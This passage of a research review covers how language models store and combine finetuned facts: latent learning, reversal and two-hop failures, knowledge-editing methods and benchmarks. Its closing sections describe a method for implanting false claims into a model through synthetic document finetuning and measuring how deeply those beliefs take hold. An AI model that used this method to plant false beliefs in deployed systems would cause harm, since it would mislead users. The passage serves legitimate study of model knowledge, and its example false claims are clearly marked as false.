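Developers can have a model write down the inferences it can draw from its prompt, then train on them. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model one sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and reversals. They also gave it the whole training set, picked out one document and asked for everything that followed from that document together with the rest. Compared with having the data in the prompt, finetuning on the original data plus these inferences gave similar but slightly worse results on reversed celebrity questions, and often better results on the hierarchy.

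The new sentences add no information about the invented world, since the old ones already implied everything in them. They move the inference from when the question is asked to training, where the model has to predict an answer that was previously only implied.

The added inferences were also more useful when the researchers split the documents into separate sentences. If a document states a fact and then restates it, the model can predict the restatement from the earlier sentence. The loss on the restatement is therefore already small, and training on it changes the weights little. After the split, the model had to predict each restatement without the earlier sentence.

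The method is limited because someone must decide beforehand which inferences are worth writing down. The instructions for single sentences included examples of reversals, which the model was later tested on. Developers who don't know how people will use a fact can't choose them as well, and the number of possible inferences grows quickly with the size of the dataset.

### Latent learning

As a general explanation, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that models mostly retain what the training task needed, in a form tied to that task. They take the term "latent learning" from experiments on rats by Blodgett in 1929 and Tolman in 1948. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but ran straight to them when later put back hungry or thirsty. The rats had learned where the food and water were before they had any use for that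 knowledge. On this account, language models mostly fail to learn in this way.

Suppose a training text consists of a passage *x* ("Plato taught Aristotle"), a question *t* ("Who did Plato teach?") and its answer f(*x*, *t*). The model may be able to answer another question, *t′* ("Who taught Aristotle?"), whenever *x* is in the prompt, but the loss doesn't require the weights to store f(*x*, *t′*) in a form that works without *x*. Retrieving the original passage puts *x* back in the prompt, which makes *t′* easier to answer.

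Lampinen and colleagues tested this on models they trained from scratch. In one experiment, each of 4,096 codebooks mapped 40 symbols to other symbols. The training data included the definition of every codebook and many messages encoded with it. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. The trained model could reproduce those definitions, and it could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in its prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, it scored close to zero at encoding them.

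Reversals gave the same result. The training data had 20,000 facts in one direction and the reverse of 19,800 of them. Despite all these examples, the model failed to reverse the remaining 200, though it could reverse facts given in its prompt.

The researchers then simulated a memory by giving the model, along with each question, three to seven earlier training texts, at least one of which contained the needed information. With these texts, the model did well on the held-out codes and reversals. Neither irrelevant texts nor larger training batches produced a comparable gain, so the improvement came from the content of the retrieved texts.

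Having the right text wasn't enough, however. The training data for reversals normally included some examples with a fact and its reverse side by side. Without them, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12%, and after a similar change to the codebooks it was about 6%. A model apparently has to be trained to use one part of a text to predict another before it can use a retrieved memory.

A maze experiment most closely resembled the work on rats. Each maze held 20 objects, and the artificial agents practised finding 15 of them. They often passed the other five but never had to look for them. Retrieved memories helped with finding these five, but the agents still succeeded far less often than with the practised objects. Finding a route takes many correct steps, rather than the single step needed to reverse a fact.

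The proposed remedy also has a parallel in the brain. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, which the paper's co-author McClelland helped develop, the hippocampus records single experiences quickly while the neocortex learns general patterns slowly. Researchers have usually explained this division as a way to keep new memories from overwriting old knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it also lets a stored episode serve purposes that were unforeseen when it happened. The animal evidence is mixed. Damage to the hippocampus abolished latent learning in rats in a 1968 experiment but not in a 1982 one.

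The account is attractive because it explains the transfer results for reversals, translation and combinations of facts with one idea. It is less good at predicting results. Under this account, training fails to support a "sufficiently different" task, but Lampinen and colleagues leave it to future work to specify fully which tasks those are. Models do sometimes act on facts spread over separate training documents, which the researchers attribute partly to chains of association. Their tests on a larger version of the hierarchy support this. When categories and properties were strongly associated, the model answered many held-out questions without retrieval, and its accuracy dropped when the researchers weakened those associations.

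### Thinking over stored facts

A model can also retrieve its own knowledge by writing it down in a chain of thought before it answers. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this in three stages:

1. They finetuned the model on 7,140 documents about each of two invented hierarchies.
2. A stronger model wrote sample chains of thought for ten questions, in which it recalled facts, questioned itself, and proposed and checked answers. The researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer and trained the model on them.
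3. They applied reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. The model practised on 974 questions about the first hierarchy and earned its reward for correct answers.

The researchers did not train the model on the second hierarchy after the first stage, so its performance on that hierarchy shows whether it learned a way of using stored facts or only the answers to one set of questions. For comparison, they trained other models on added inferences about the first hierarchy, then used reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

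The thinking model did much better on questions that required chaining facts than the model trained on added inferences. On syllogisms, it did almost as well as a model with the whole dataset in its prompt. It kept almost all of this ability on the second hierarchy, where adding inferences was no better than ordinary finetuning. The second hierarchy had the same structure as the first, with new names and several changed properties, so the experiment shows transfer to new facts more clearly than to new kinds of problem.

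*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) provides further evidence that a way of using facts can transfer separately from the facts themselves. Finetuning on some subjects taught a small model to infer from examples in the prompt which attribute to recall, and the model could then do the same for subjects left out of the finetuning. As with the request forms in Jang and colleagues' study, the finetuning improved access to facts the model already had.

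Reversals remained hard when no chain of other facts led to the answer. On the celebrity data, ordinary finetuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. The thinking model sometimes succeeded, but its accuracy on a single attempt was low and well below that of a model with the data in its prompt. The thinking model guessed a name, recalled that person's description and compared it with the question, which uses only the trained direction, from name to description.

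A published example shows how laborious this is. Asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model went through more than twenty other people before it reached Dominic Mullins, the right answer. It credited two of them with the same series of detective novels and never corrected the error. A similar error about Mullins would have made the model reject him. The researchers had also trained the model to produce random names from the list so that each could come up as a guess. Going through a list is feasible for 120 celebrities, but hardly for everyone in a large model's training data.

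### Predicting which facts will transfer

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) found a better way than recall to predict which facts a model can build on. They took facts that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then finetuned a model on statements that the emblem of Paris shows a crab, without mentioning continents, and asked it for the emblem of Munich. A model that connects the new fact to its knowledge that Paris is in Europe should say "crab".

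Before this finetuning, they trained a simple probe to read the original answer from the model's hidden state at the subject's name. The probe reduces the state to 16 numbers, z, and calculates the probability of each answer as softmax(Wz + b), where W and b are fitted weights. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, as shown earlier for the table of venoms. If the probe works on places it wasn't fitted to, the continent is *linearly readable*, meaning that a weighted sum is enough to find it.

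Across 70 relations, linear readability correlated with success on held-out subjects at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Every model learned the trained labels perfectly, so differences in memorisation can't explain the result. Recall of the original facts correlated less strongly with that success, at 0.63 to 0.74. After Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of subjects and answers, and how common the subjects were in a large collection of text, readability still correlated with success at 0.70 to 0.82.

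Part of this strength probably comes from the design, since the probe sorts unseen places by continent and the finetuned model has to sort unseen places by a new name for the continent. The errors provide further evidence. When a model gave the wrong animal for a place, the researchers translated the animal back into the continent it stood for. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of these errors across all relations, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors. For the original model's top three answers in recall, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. Finetuning seems to build more on the structure that the probe reads than on the answers the model gives in recall.

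A model can thus recall a fact reliably and still be unable to build on it, and tests of recall alone would miss this failure. The experiment did not test reversals or logical deductions, so it is unknown whether linear readability predicts those too. It also did not test whether making a relation more readable improves transfer, so readability may be a sign of some other property that causes transfer.

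The predictor may also need to be measured again as a model develops. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same finetuning to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, and found that how well the copies generalised from it varied. It conjectures that the representations behind such generalisation can suddenly break or recover during pretraining.

### Whether search and written reasoning close the gap

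If models reason well over text in the prompt, then for many uses developers can give them search tools and time to think instead of trying to improve how the weights store facts. *CL-bench* (2026) presents learning from the prompt as a compelling alternative to finetuning, because it makes a model a specialist at once without changing its weights. A search engine finds a document containing "dovamine" whether the name comes first or last, so a searchable copy of the training text largely removes the problem of reversals. Written reasoning handles many questions that chain facts. Current chatbots rely on both search and written reasoning, which makes the closed-book failures in this literature less damaging in practice than they look.

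But relying on the prompt also has limits. *CL-bench* calls learning from context a current bottleneck, and Lampinen and colleagues had to shorten their prompts so that in-context learning was not at a disadvantage in the comparison with finetuning. More importantly, someone or something has to select the right text to put in the prompt. In the latent learning experiments, the researchers selected it using their knowledge of what each question required. For the text version of the maze, they had to choose memories that began at or near the agent's current position. They acknowledge that they did not solve the problem of finding the right memory.

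That problem is hardest when the question gives no hint that a fact is relevant. Suppose one document says dovamine treats karsil venom, and another, about kidney disease, says dialysis patients must avoid it. Someone asks what to pack for a hike in karsil country with her brother, who is on dialysis. A search for karsil antidotes finds the first document, which seems to answer the question. To find the second, the model has to check whether dialysis affects the choice of antidote. If the model had integrated the warning, the word "dovamine" or "dialysis" might have been enough for it to recall the warning.

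A developer could tell the model to check every drug against every illness mentioned in a conversation. This would work in this case because the developer foresaw this type of connection, and training on added inferences requires the same foresight. For connections nobody foresaw, the model needs enough knowledge in its weights to notice that there is something to look up.

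## Combining a new fact with other facts

To warn the hiker about her brother's dialysis, a model has to connect karsil venom to dovamine, and dovamine to the patients who must avoid it. A two-hop question tests the shortest chain of this kind. For example, answering "Which cabinet holds the antidote to karsil venom?" requires knowing that dovamine is the antidote and where it is kept, but the question doesn't mention dovamine, the bridge entity that connects the two facts. A model that can write a chain of thought can name dovamine first, which leaves an ordinary question about where it is kept. If the model has to answer immediately, it must do both steps without writing dovamine down, which is a form of latent reasoning.

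### Shortcuts and the score to expect

Models can answer some two-hop questions without combining facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, give the example of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". A model could identify John Lennon and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono, but it may also have read a text that answers the whole question, or associate her name with the song. They cite work in which Lindsey and colleagues found both real two-hop circuits and shortcut circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

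To check for shortcuts, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) replaced the subject of each question with one that has a different bridge. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original answer to 7.9% of the questions, which suggests that it had never used the bridge for those.

Tests of edited facts contain another kind of easy question. If the edited fact comes last in the chain, the answer is the name the model was trained to produce. This was true of 241 of the 300 two-hop cases Shi ran on Qwen2.5-7B. Finetuned models answered 81–89% of these questions correctly, but only about 30% of those where the new fact came first and the model had to use it to reach the next fact. Averaging over both kinds makes the models look much better at combining facts than they are.

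Even without shortcuts, a two-hop score means little unless the tester knows how well the model recalls each fact on its own. Suppose it gets 95% of the antidotes and 90% of the cabinets right. If it could combine any two facts it knew, and its errors on the two were independent, it would answer 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of the two-hop questions correctly. Even if the errors were not independent, it would know both facts for between 85% and 90% of the questions. With 60% on each fact, the range would be 20% to 60%, so it would be safer to count only the questions for which the model answered both single questions correctly.

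Guessing also adds to the score. Let P be the share of questions for which the model knows both facts, c the share of those pairs that it actually combines, and g its chance of guessing right when it doesn't combine them. Then

score = cP + (1 − cP)g.

With four cabinets, the chance of guessing correctly, g, is 0.25. If the model has learned both facts in 85.5% of the pairs (P = 0.855), it would score 89% by combining all of those pairs and 25% by combining none. A score of 41% would mean that it combines about a quarter of the pairs it has learned.

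### Invented facts, trained apart or together

Balesni and colleagues ruled out most shortcuts by inventing 693 chains of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birth city. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The researchers trained models on both facts in every chain, in separate documents and with 30 paraphrases of each. For 450 of the chains, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, with and without a chain of thought. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243.

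All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) recalled the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even after training on 450 similar chains of facts. For the two open models, the loss on the correct city stayed about equal to the loss on a random city from the test set throughout training, so there was no sign of even a weak link.

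The result changed when the model already knew one of the two facts. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that the favourite programming language of an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. It already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala. A two-hop question would then ask who created Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language. Across 17 small sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. If it could combine any two facts it recalled, it would answer about 64% of the two-hop questions correctly. Without a chain of thought, it answered about 20% correctly.

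Some of that 20% probably came from guessing. When Shi ran nearly the same test on Llama-3-8B before teaching it the new facts, the model scored 8%. Putting these figures into the formula suggests that the model combined roughly a fifth of the pairs it knew. The rate is low, but it shows that a model can combine facts from separate documents, because nothing in pretraining connects an invented person to Odersky.

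The design builds on work by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt on "extractive structures", a theoretical framework for the circuits involved in two-hop reasoning. Their results covered only one type of entity, as in links from a person to a city. Balesni and colleagues don't know why half-invented chains work better than fully invented ones. Preliminary experiments suggested that the learning rate, the number of training passes and the use of paraphrases don't explain the difference.

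Llama 3 8B also answered some fully invented questions when both facts in a chain always appeared in the same training document, or when both were in its prompt among ten unrelated chains. The same-document result is weak evidence that the model combined the facts, because training on a text about Russ that later mentions Showing can link the two directly, letting the model answer without going through Hay.

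### The order of the layers

A transformer passes each token through its layers once, in a fixed order, so it has to find dovamine before it reaches the layers that link dovamine to the red cabinet. If it finds dovamine at layer 20 and the link is in layer 10, it has already passed the layer it needs. A chain of thought avoids this problem because the written word "dovamine" is processed from the first layer. The fixed order also helps explain why Dai and colleagues could recover some answers by moving a hidden state from one layer to another.

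Facts that don't depend on each other should be easier to use together, since the model can look them up at the same time. In tests from January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 got 85% of sums right when adding an element's atomic number to a person's age at death without written steps. On questions where it needed one fact to look up the next, it scored lower than Opus 4, which got 31%.

But layer order can't fully explain the failure with invented facts. If training put facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and models would answer about half of the questions instead of almost none. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order by training layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the marriages, layers 12 to 24 on the birth cities, and then all the layers on two-hop questions. The loss on unseen questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. They then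 tried an extra loss that pushed a middle layer to represent the spouse. The model learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a possible reason models fail to combine facts they know. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on symbols, using two-hop questions in which the first fact leads to a bridge and the second leads from the bridge to the answer. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some as part of two-hop questions. It learned to answer new questions if their second fact had already been the second fact in a training question. Later in training, it also improved on such questions when their first fact had only appeared alone. But if the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

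The model's hidden states suggest that it failed two-hop questions because its later layers had never learned to look up the facts needed for the second step. In a two-hop question, the model had worked out the bridge by layer 5, and the later layers had to use it to look up the answer. In a single question, the model had already worked out the answer by layer 5, so the later layers only had to turn it into an output word. To test this explanation, the researchers trained the later layers further on these facts, with hidden states as input instead of words. Accuracy on the questions that the model had failed rose substantially, although it hadn't seen any new two-hop examples.

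### Storing a fact twice

On this account, a fact that comes first in some chains and last in others needs one copy in the lower layers and another in the upper layers. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) looked for the extra copy by measuring how much models of different sizes could learn. They started from an earlier estimate that a fully trained transformer can hold about two bits of information per weight.

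If 1,000 people each have 17 relations to others, such as mother or boss, storing every relation once would take about 1,000 × 17 × 10, or 170,000 bits, because it takes about 10 bits to pick one person out of 1,000. Storing every relation twice would take 340,000 bits. A model that memorised the answer to every two-hop question ("Who is Bob's mother's boss?") separately would need 1,000 × 17 × 17 × 10, or almost 2.9 million bits.

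Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million weights on datasets of 1,000 to 250,000 invented people. When the models answered two-hop questions directly, the amount they learned at each size best fitted storing each fact twice. When they wrote out the intermediate person, it fitted storing each fact once. Tests on unseen questions also supported double storage for direct answers, because models could answer a new question only if both of its facts had appeared in the same positions in other two-hop questions. Learning the facts from one-hop questions wasn't enough.

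The capacity estimates are rough. The models held about 1.6 bits per weight on single facts rather than two, and the researchers acknowledge that they were testing two hypotheses at once. Probes also gave no support for double storage. The intermediate person was no easier to read from the hidden states of models that seemed to combine facts than from those of models that memorised whole answers. The results conflict on one point with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose model eventually handled a new fact at the start of the chain, while the models of Johnston and colleagues never did.

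Models may also fail to combine facts because memorising whole answers is easier at first. When Johnston and colleagues gave each person four relations instead of 17, some small models filled their capacity with separate two-hop answers. They did not move on to learning the single facts, because doing so would at first have made those answers worse.

Knowledge editing is further evidence that one copy of a fact isn't enough. The editing method AlphaEdit writes a new fact into the early layers that process its subject's name. Shi found that the edited models correctly answered 30–58% of two-hop questions when only the first fact in the chain was new. They correctly answered 6–12% when only the last fact was new, because the question then never names that fact's subject.

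If the upper layers lack their own copy of a fact, running the same layers twice should help. Zhang and colleagues built a looped model that does this, and it did well on every type of two-hop question. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that looping isn't always enough. When the bridge entity, which links the two facts, had never played that role in training, an ordinary eight-layer transformer and a plain looped model each answered at most 1.2% of the questions correctly. Zhang and Chen think that looping alone may need many more two-hop examples than they used.

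They then designed looped models that pass the bridge into the second round in the same form as an input word. The most successful version for next-token training reached 98–100% two-hop accuracy and stayed close to that level when the loss covered only the answer to each question. When the loss covered every token, as in ordinary language-model training, accuracy peaked at 78% on average and ended between 14% and 86%. The model still recalled both facts while its two-hop accuracy fell. Ordinary training can therefore weaken the ability to combine facts without weakening memory of them, at least in these small models.

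### Facts that models already knew

Large models have become much better at combining facts from pretraining. In the tests from January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without writing out its reasoning, while GPT-4 answered about 10% and 4%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. One three-hop question that Gemini 3 Pro got right asked for the flower of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. The model had to get from Pushkin to 37, from 37 to Nebraska and from Nebraska to goldenrod. Few texts are likely to connect Pushkin with goldenrod, so the model probably did not memorise the answer.

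These scores depend partly on extra computation. Each prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the model more tokens to process but no information about the answer. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. The model also has no setting to turn off reasoning, so the tester began its answer for it and marked any response that returned written reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning may still have gone undetected.

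The improvement doesn't show whether models can combine newly taught facts. Well-known facts appear many times in pretraining, often in longer descriptions such as "the flower of the thirty-seventh state," which give the model practice at using one fact to reach another. In the small models studied by Zhang and colleagues and by Johnston and colleagues, a fact had to appear in such chains before the model could use it as the last step. Finetuning usually states a new fact only on its own.

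### A word to say or an entity to read

Shi compared known and newly taught facts in the same models, using 213 questions in which the new fact led to the bridge. The three models answered 51–54% of such questions correctly with their original facts, and 30% after ordinary finetuning on the new facts. In one example, the new fact was that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country, the finetuned model answered with the bridge, "Latvia".

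Shi argues that finetuning trains the model to output "Latvia", while the next step needs a hidden state that represents Latvia as an entity. Balesni and colleagues had suggested a similar mismatch, in which a state that is good for producing a word is unsuitable for looking something up. When Qwen2.5-7B processes a description such as "the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship", it forms a hidden state at the end of the description and uses that state to process later words until about layer 24 of 28. Finetuning increased the share of questions in which the layer 24 state was closer to the new entity than to the old one, but only from 23% to 38%.

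To test whether this caused the failures, Shi replaced the state with the one the original model forms when it processes the new entity in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Latvia". On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% for several methods of training the model on the fact. The model could therefore take the next step in many more cases when it started from a suitable state.

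The proposed fix, LEGIBLE, trains the model to form that state itself. It adds this term to the usual loss:

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

Here h is the model's state at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and e is the original model's state at "Latvia" in the neutral sentence. Both come from the layer where later words stop using information from the description. Another term keeps the states for a few other people close to their original values. The table shows the percentage of the 213 questions that each model answered correctly.

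| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CaKE, which adds reasoning practice | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

CaKE trains on practice questions that another language model writes for each new fact, but it did no better overall than ordinary finetuning. LEGIBLE uses no two-hop questions, and its gain seems to come from the state it targets. When Shi instead targeted the direction that makes the model output the new name, and changed nothing else, accuracy was only 22–23%.

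LEGIBLE also worked on the half-invented chains of Balesni and colleagues. It raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 17% with ordinary finetuning to 49%, about two-thirds of the way to the 67% the model reached when the question named the bridge.

Ordinary finetuning can even make a familiar fact harder to use. Shi trained Qwen2.5-7B again on true facts it could already recall. Ordinary finetuning lowered accuracy from 75% to 57% on new two-hop questions, which combined facts the model could recall separately, while LEGIBLE raised it to 89% using the same text. The text contained no new or false information, so the drop likely came from how finetuning changed the model's internal states.

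The method still causes a large loss of related knowledge. After LEGIBLE training, Qwen2.5-7B kept 66% of its correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, such as other people's citizenship, compared with 42% after ordinary finetuning. The scores in the table are also generous, because a short output counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. When Shi rejected outputs that also named the bridge or the old answer, and required the right answer in the first clause, LEGIBLE's score on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 71% to 50%, and the score for ordinary finetuning fell from 30% to 15%.

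Shi's bridge entities were all real and already known to the models. Hay exists only in the finetuning text, so the original model has no knowledge of him that could provide a useful target state. The results therefore don't show whether LEGIBLE would help with fully invented chains, where Balesni and colleagues found no cases of models combining the facts.

### When the reasoning itself is missing

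Whether a model's reasoning is intact, as Shi describes it, depends on how much training the model has had. In a later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch and gave them a two-hop question with all the facts in the prompt. Three sentences gave people's birth years, and three more each identified someone else as born in the same year as one of them. The models had to give the birth year of one of these other people, so guessing among the three years would succeed 33.3% of the time.

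Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%. By the formula above, this means they combined the two sentences about a quarter of the time. Every other type of model in the comparison scored within five points of guessing. All of them could retrieve a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time from a similarly short prompt. When Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt, even the largest transformers lost most of their advantage over guessing.

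These results are compatible with Shi's. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining, while Shi used models that had been further trained to follow instructions. Shi's models were probably also trained on much more text, since Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of them, was trained on about fifteen times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-weight models. A model like Shi's can combine many facts from pretraining, so when it fails to combine a new one, a plausible cause is the way finetuning stored that fact. Allen-Zhu's models could barely combine two sentences they were given, so better storage alone would probably not have helped.

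Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples to the training text early in pretraining, because two-hop reasoning may be hard to add later. The usual control for checking whether a particular model lacks this skill is to put both facts in the prompt and ask for the answer without written steps.

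## Transfer to consequences and practical tasks

A two-hop question makes the need for an inference obvious, but most practical tasks don't. If a nurse asks a model to list supplies for a clinic in karsil country, a useful answer includes dovamine, even though the nurse never mentions venom. Much of the research on this kind of transfer comes from knowledge editing, where changing a fact should also change whatever depends on it.

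### How a local edit works

The editing methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit treat a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. At the last token of a subject's name, the input is a list of numbers called the key, k. The output, Wk, is called the value, and it passes information about the subject to later layers. To change a fact, the method works out a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then changes W so that the key produces v*. For a single fact, the simplest such change is to add

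Δ = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

to W. The output for any other input q then shifts by (v* − Wk) × (k·q)/(k·k), so the fraction (k·q)/(k·k) is the share of the edit that reaches q. If k is (1, 0), an input of (0.95, 0.1) receives 95% of the edit and an input of (0.05, 1) receives 5%. The edit spreads to cues that produce a similar key, whether or not they have any logical connection to the fact.

AlphaEdit also protects other knowledge by allowing only changes that leave the layer's output the same for keys from a large body of reference text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 20,000 Wikipedia samples as the reference text in *Believe It or Not*. They note that the key at the end of a name also contains information about the sentence up to that point. If the edit's wording puts a long preamble before the name, the new answer becomes attached partly to the preamble, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's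 models attached an employer to the rest of a biography.

### One edit and its ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests edits against six criteria. The table applies these criteria to a hypothetical edit that makes George Orwell, who had two sisters and no brother, the brother of Albert Einstein.

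| Criterion | Prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Albert Einstein's siblings include… | George Orwell |
| Compositionality I (a fact about the new object) | The birthplace of George Orwell's brother is… | Ulm |
| Compositionality II (a description of the subject) | The brother of the author of *Animal Farm* is… | Albert Einstein |
| Subject aliasing | Eric Blair's brother is… | Albert Einstein |
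| Preservation | George Orwell's sisters are… | Marjorie and Avril |
| Relation specificity | George Orwell's mother is… | Ida Blair |

Preservation and relation specificity check that the edit leaves other facts alone. The other four criteria check that it spreads.

In a recent test of 100 edits, AlphaEdit scored 1.00 on subject aliasing but only 0.21 on logical generalisation. The lookup-table picture may explain the difference. "Eric Blair" and "George Orwell" name the same man, so their keys may be similar at the edited layer. "Albert Einstein" has a different key, and if that key is among those AlphaEdit protects, the method prevents a change that logic requires.

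Other editing methods show a similar pattern on real facts. Thede and colleagues tested four methods on WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of changing facts from Wikidata. The table gives the change in score after training or editing, in percentage points, averaged over two models.

| Test | GRACE | MEMIT | MEMOIR | SEEKR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained question | +75.5 | +38.1 | +52.2 | +41.9 |
| Paraphrase | 0.0 | +22.8 | +38.1 | +20.2 |
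| Several facts chained | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −1.9 |
| Neighbouring facts | 0.0 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −0.9 |

GRACE keeps its updates in a separate lookup store, which apparently responds only to the original question. SEEKR finetunes the model and also replays earlier examples. None of the four methods improved the model's answers to questions that required chaining the new fact with other facts.

### Facts without a single set of consequences

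A low score on such tests is evidence of poor integration only if the expected answers are right. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues object in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that a counterfactual edit often has no single correct set of consequences, because it contradicts some of the model's other beliefs without specifying which to give up.

The Orwell edit has this problem. If Orwell and Einstein were brothers, their mother could be either Orwell's mother, Ida Blair, or Einstein's, Pauline Koch. The benchmark's expected answer is "Ida Blair", so a model that inferred "Pauline Koch" would fail. It is also unclear whether Einstein's sister Maja should now count as Orwell's sister, along with Marjorie and Avril.

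The objection is strong for distant consequences, but it doesn't apply to every failure. In any world where Orwell is Einstein's brother, Einstein is Orwell's brother, so a model whose output contradicts this is wrong. The objection is also weaker for true updates, because the real world determines what follows from them.

Slocum and colleagues deal with it by specifying much more than one fact. For each claim they want to implant, they write a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with its background, supporting evidence and implications. They give the example of the false claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. The claim alone doesn't determine whether a year on Earth would have a different length or whether some other mechanism would keep it the same. A universe context can specify which, giving testers a definite answer to compare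 with the model's.

### Implanting a claim with documents

Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth, or how much an implanted claim works like knowledge from pretraining. They divided it into generality (whether the model uses the claim in related tasks), robustness (whether the claim holds up under scrutiny and argument) and internal representation (whether the model's hidden states represent the claim as they represent true statements). They tested 24 false claims, grouped into four classes by plausibility.

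| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

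The researchers implanted each claim separately in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that the model reads before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one. For editing, they split the background story into single-sentence facts and inserted them with AlphaEdit. This was awkward because a short fact such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and a longer version makes the key noisy. Writing more versions of each fact didn't consistently help.

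Synthetic document finetuning needs much more text:

1. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It then thinks up specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them.
2. The researchers put the same short marker at the top of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
3. They finetune the model to predict the next token in all this text, as in pretraining, but leave the marker out of the loss.

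Each claim had 40,000 documents averaging about 500 tokens, or about 20 million in total, at a cost of roughly $80. The marker and the web pages reduce a side effect of such narrow training. Without them, a model that had learned a false claim about the drug Relyvrio sometimes mentioned the drug when answering distantly related healthcare questions.

### Tasks, causal questions and estimates

The generality tests test the claim only indirectly. In the downstream tasks, the model with the false baking temperature might have to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a recipe. Causal questions are about things the claim would affect, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. In Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of assumptions, the claim is several steps removed from the answer. One example is estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which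 depends on how long the ovens last, which in turn depends on how hot they run.

Prompting and synthetic documents both led models to use the implanted claims in all three tests, though less consistently in practical tasks when a claim was egregious. Editing mostly failed to do this. A model trained on the inverse-cube law changed its estimate of the chance of finding exoplanets. The training documents were all in English, but models gave answers in line with the claims just as often when the researchers asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Oji and colleagues found much weaker transfer from English to Persian, but they tested a far smaller model and had it choose among plausible candidates.

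One of the subtle claims is that traders unconsciously favour prices related by Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked the models whether a finance degree should require courses in psychology. The model trained on documents recommended them, citing the invented discoverer of the effect and a hedge fund from the background story. The edited model gave a balanced answer that mentioned neither. The prompted model answered almost exactly like the one trained on documents.

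In another example, the models estimated the tuition income of programmes combining psychology and finance in the north-eastern United States. The model trained on documents mentioned the Fibonacci effect and estimated about $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the effect but estimated $23 million, about the same as the edited model, which didn't mention it. The false claim may have raised the first estimate, but single answers like these can't establish that.

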